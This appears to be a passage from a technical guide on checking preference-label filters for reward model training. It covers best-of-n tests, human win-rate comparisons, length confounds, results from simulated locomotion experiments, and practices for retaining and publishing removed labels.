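A second test of a filter, which takes little compute, is to have the reward model trained on the filtered labels choose the best of several responses. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its accuracy scores strongly predicted how well reward models did this. After reinforcement learning, results also depended on whether the reward model and the trained model came from the same model family. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adds that accuracy can mislead because it counts every wrong ranking equally, although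 some hardly affect training and others can help. The paper's adjusted accuracy measures usually predicted the trained model's performance better, but the relationship could still be weak.

If the filter will affect an important model, the developer should also train one model on the filtered data and another on the data with labels removed at random, then have people compare their responses. Distinguishing a 55% win rate from 50% at two standard errors takes about 400 comparisons. The judges should include people the filter would have removed, because judges who all pass the filter are likely to prefer the model trained on the filtered data.

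The developer should also compare response lengths. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a model that predicted people's choices from the source of each summary and the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate the preference rate for summaries of equal length. This adjustment lowered the rate at which people preferred their trained models' summaries to human-written ones by about 5 percentage points. A filter could produce a gain of that size just by causing the trained model to write longer responses.

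### Different labels, similar behaviour

Better agreement with a standard doesn't always lead to better behaviour. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a simulated figure to stand, walk and run. Fifty people judged each pair of movements, and the team used the majority choice. A program labelled the same pairs using the task's built-in reward. The table shows results after one round of labels, where 1 means the figure earned as much reward as one trained directly on the built-in reward.

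| Task | Labels that matched | Trained on people's labels | Trained on the program's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 | 0.96 |

The people's labels matched the program's least on running, where the results were most similar. The people's labels led to higher rewards on all three tasks, even though the program had used that same reward to label the pairs. Judging the people by their agreement with the program would have underrated them.

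This was very early in training, when even a figure trained on the built-in reward had had little time to learn to run. The match rate was also lower because people could record ties, which the program never did. Later, the program's labels worked better than people's on all three tasks (0.96 versus 0.61 for standing). Two sets of labels with low agreement can therefore produce either similar or different behaviour.

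Metcalf and colleagues also tested a filter against random selection. They trained on the 100 pairs with the most agreement among people, 100 random pairs, or the 100 with the least agreement.

| Task | Random pairs | Most agreement | Least agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Run | 1.01 | 1.08 | 0.87 |

Random pairs did better than high-agreement pairs on two tasks, and the small difference on the running task was within the variation between runs. Without the random set, the filter would have looked successful, because high-agreement pairs beat low-agreement ones every time. This test selected pairs rather than workers, and taking the majority vote of 50 people had already removed most random errors. Filtering could help more in a dataset with one label per pair.

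### What to keep and publish

Future researchers can check a filter only if the developer keeps the responses it removed, which few teams do. Fleisig and colleagues call for datasets to include the removed responses and a description of the filtering method.

Each label should carry an anonymous worker code that stays the same across batches. Without it, nobody can calculate a worker's agreement rate or check whether a few workers made most of the unusual choices. The developer should also record when the worker made the choice, how long it took, which response was on the left and which instructions applied. Each expert's answer should be stored separately so that others can see where the experts disagreed.

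Removed labels should stay in the dataset, marked with the reason for removal and the worker's score at the time. Users can then leave them out, give them less weight or try another filtering rule. If privacy or the terms of the workers' consent prevent publication, the developer can keep the labels internally and publish summary figures. A worker code shouldn't come with an exact age, town and occupation, because together these can identify someone even without a name.

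The published description should give the exact rule, when the developer finalized it, and any other rules the developer tried. It should report how many workers and labels the rule removed, broken down by language and type of prompt, and the results for all three training sets against each group of judges. It should also cover failed filters and the size of each loss, so that other developers can tell whether a filter did serious harm or almost none.
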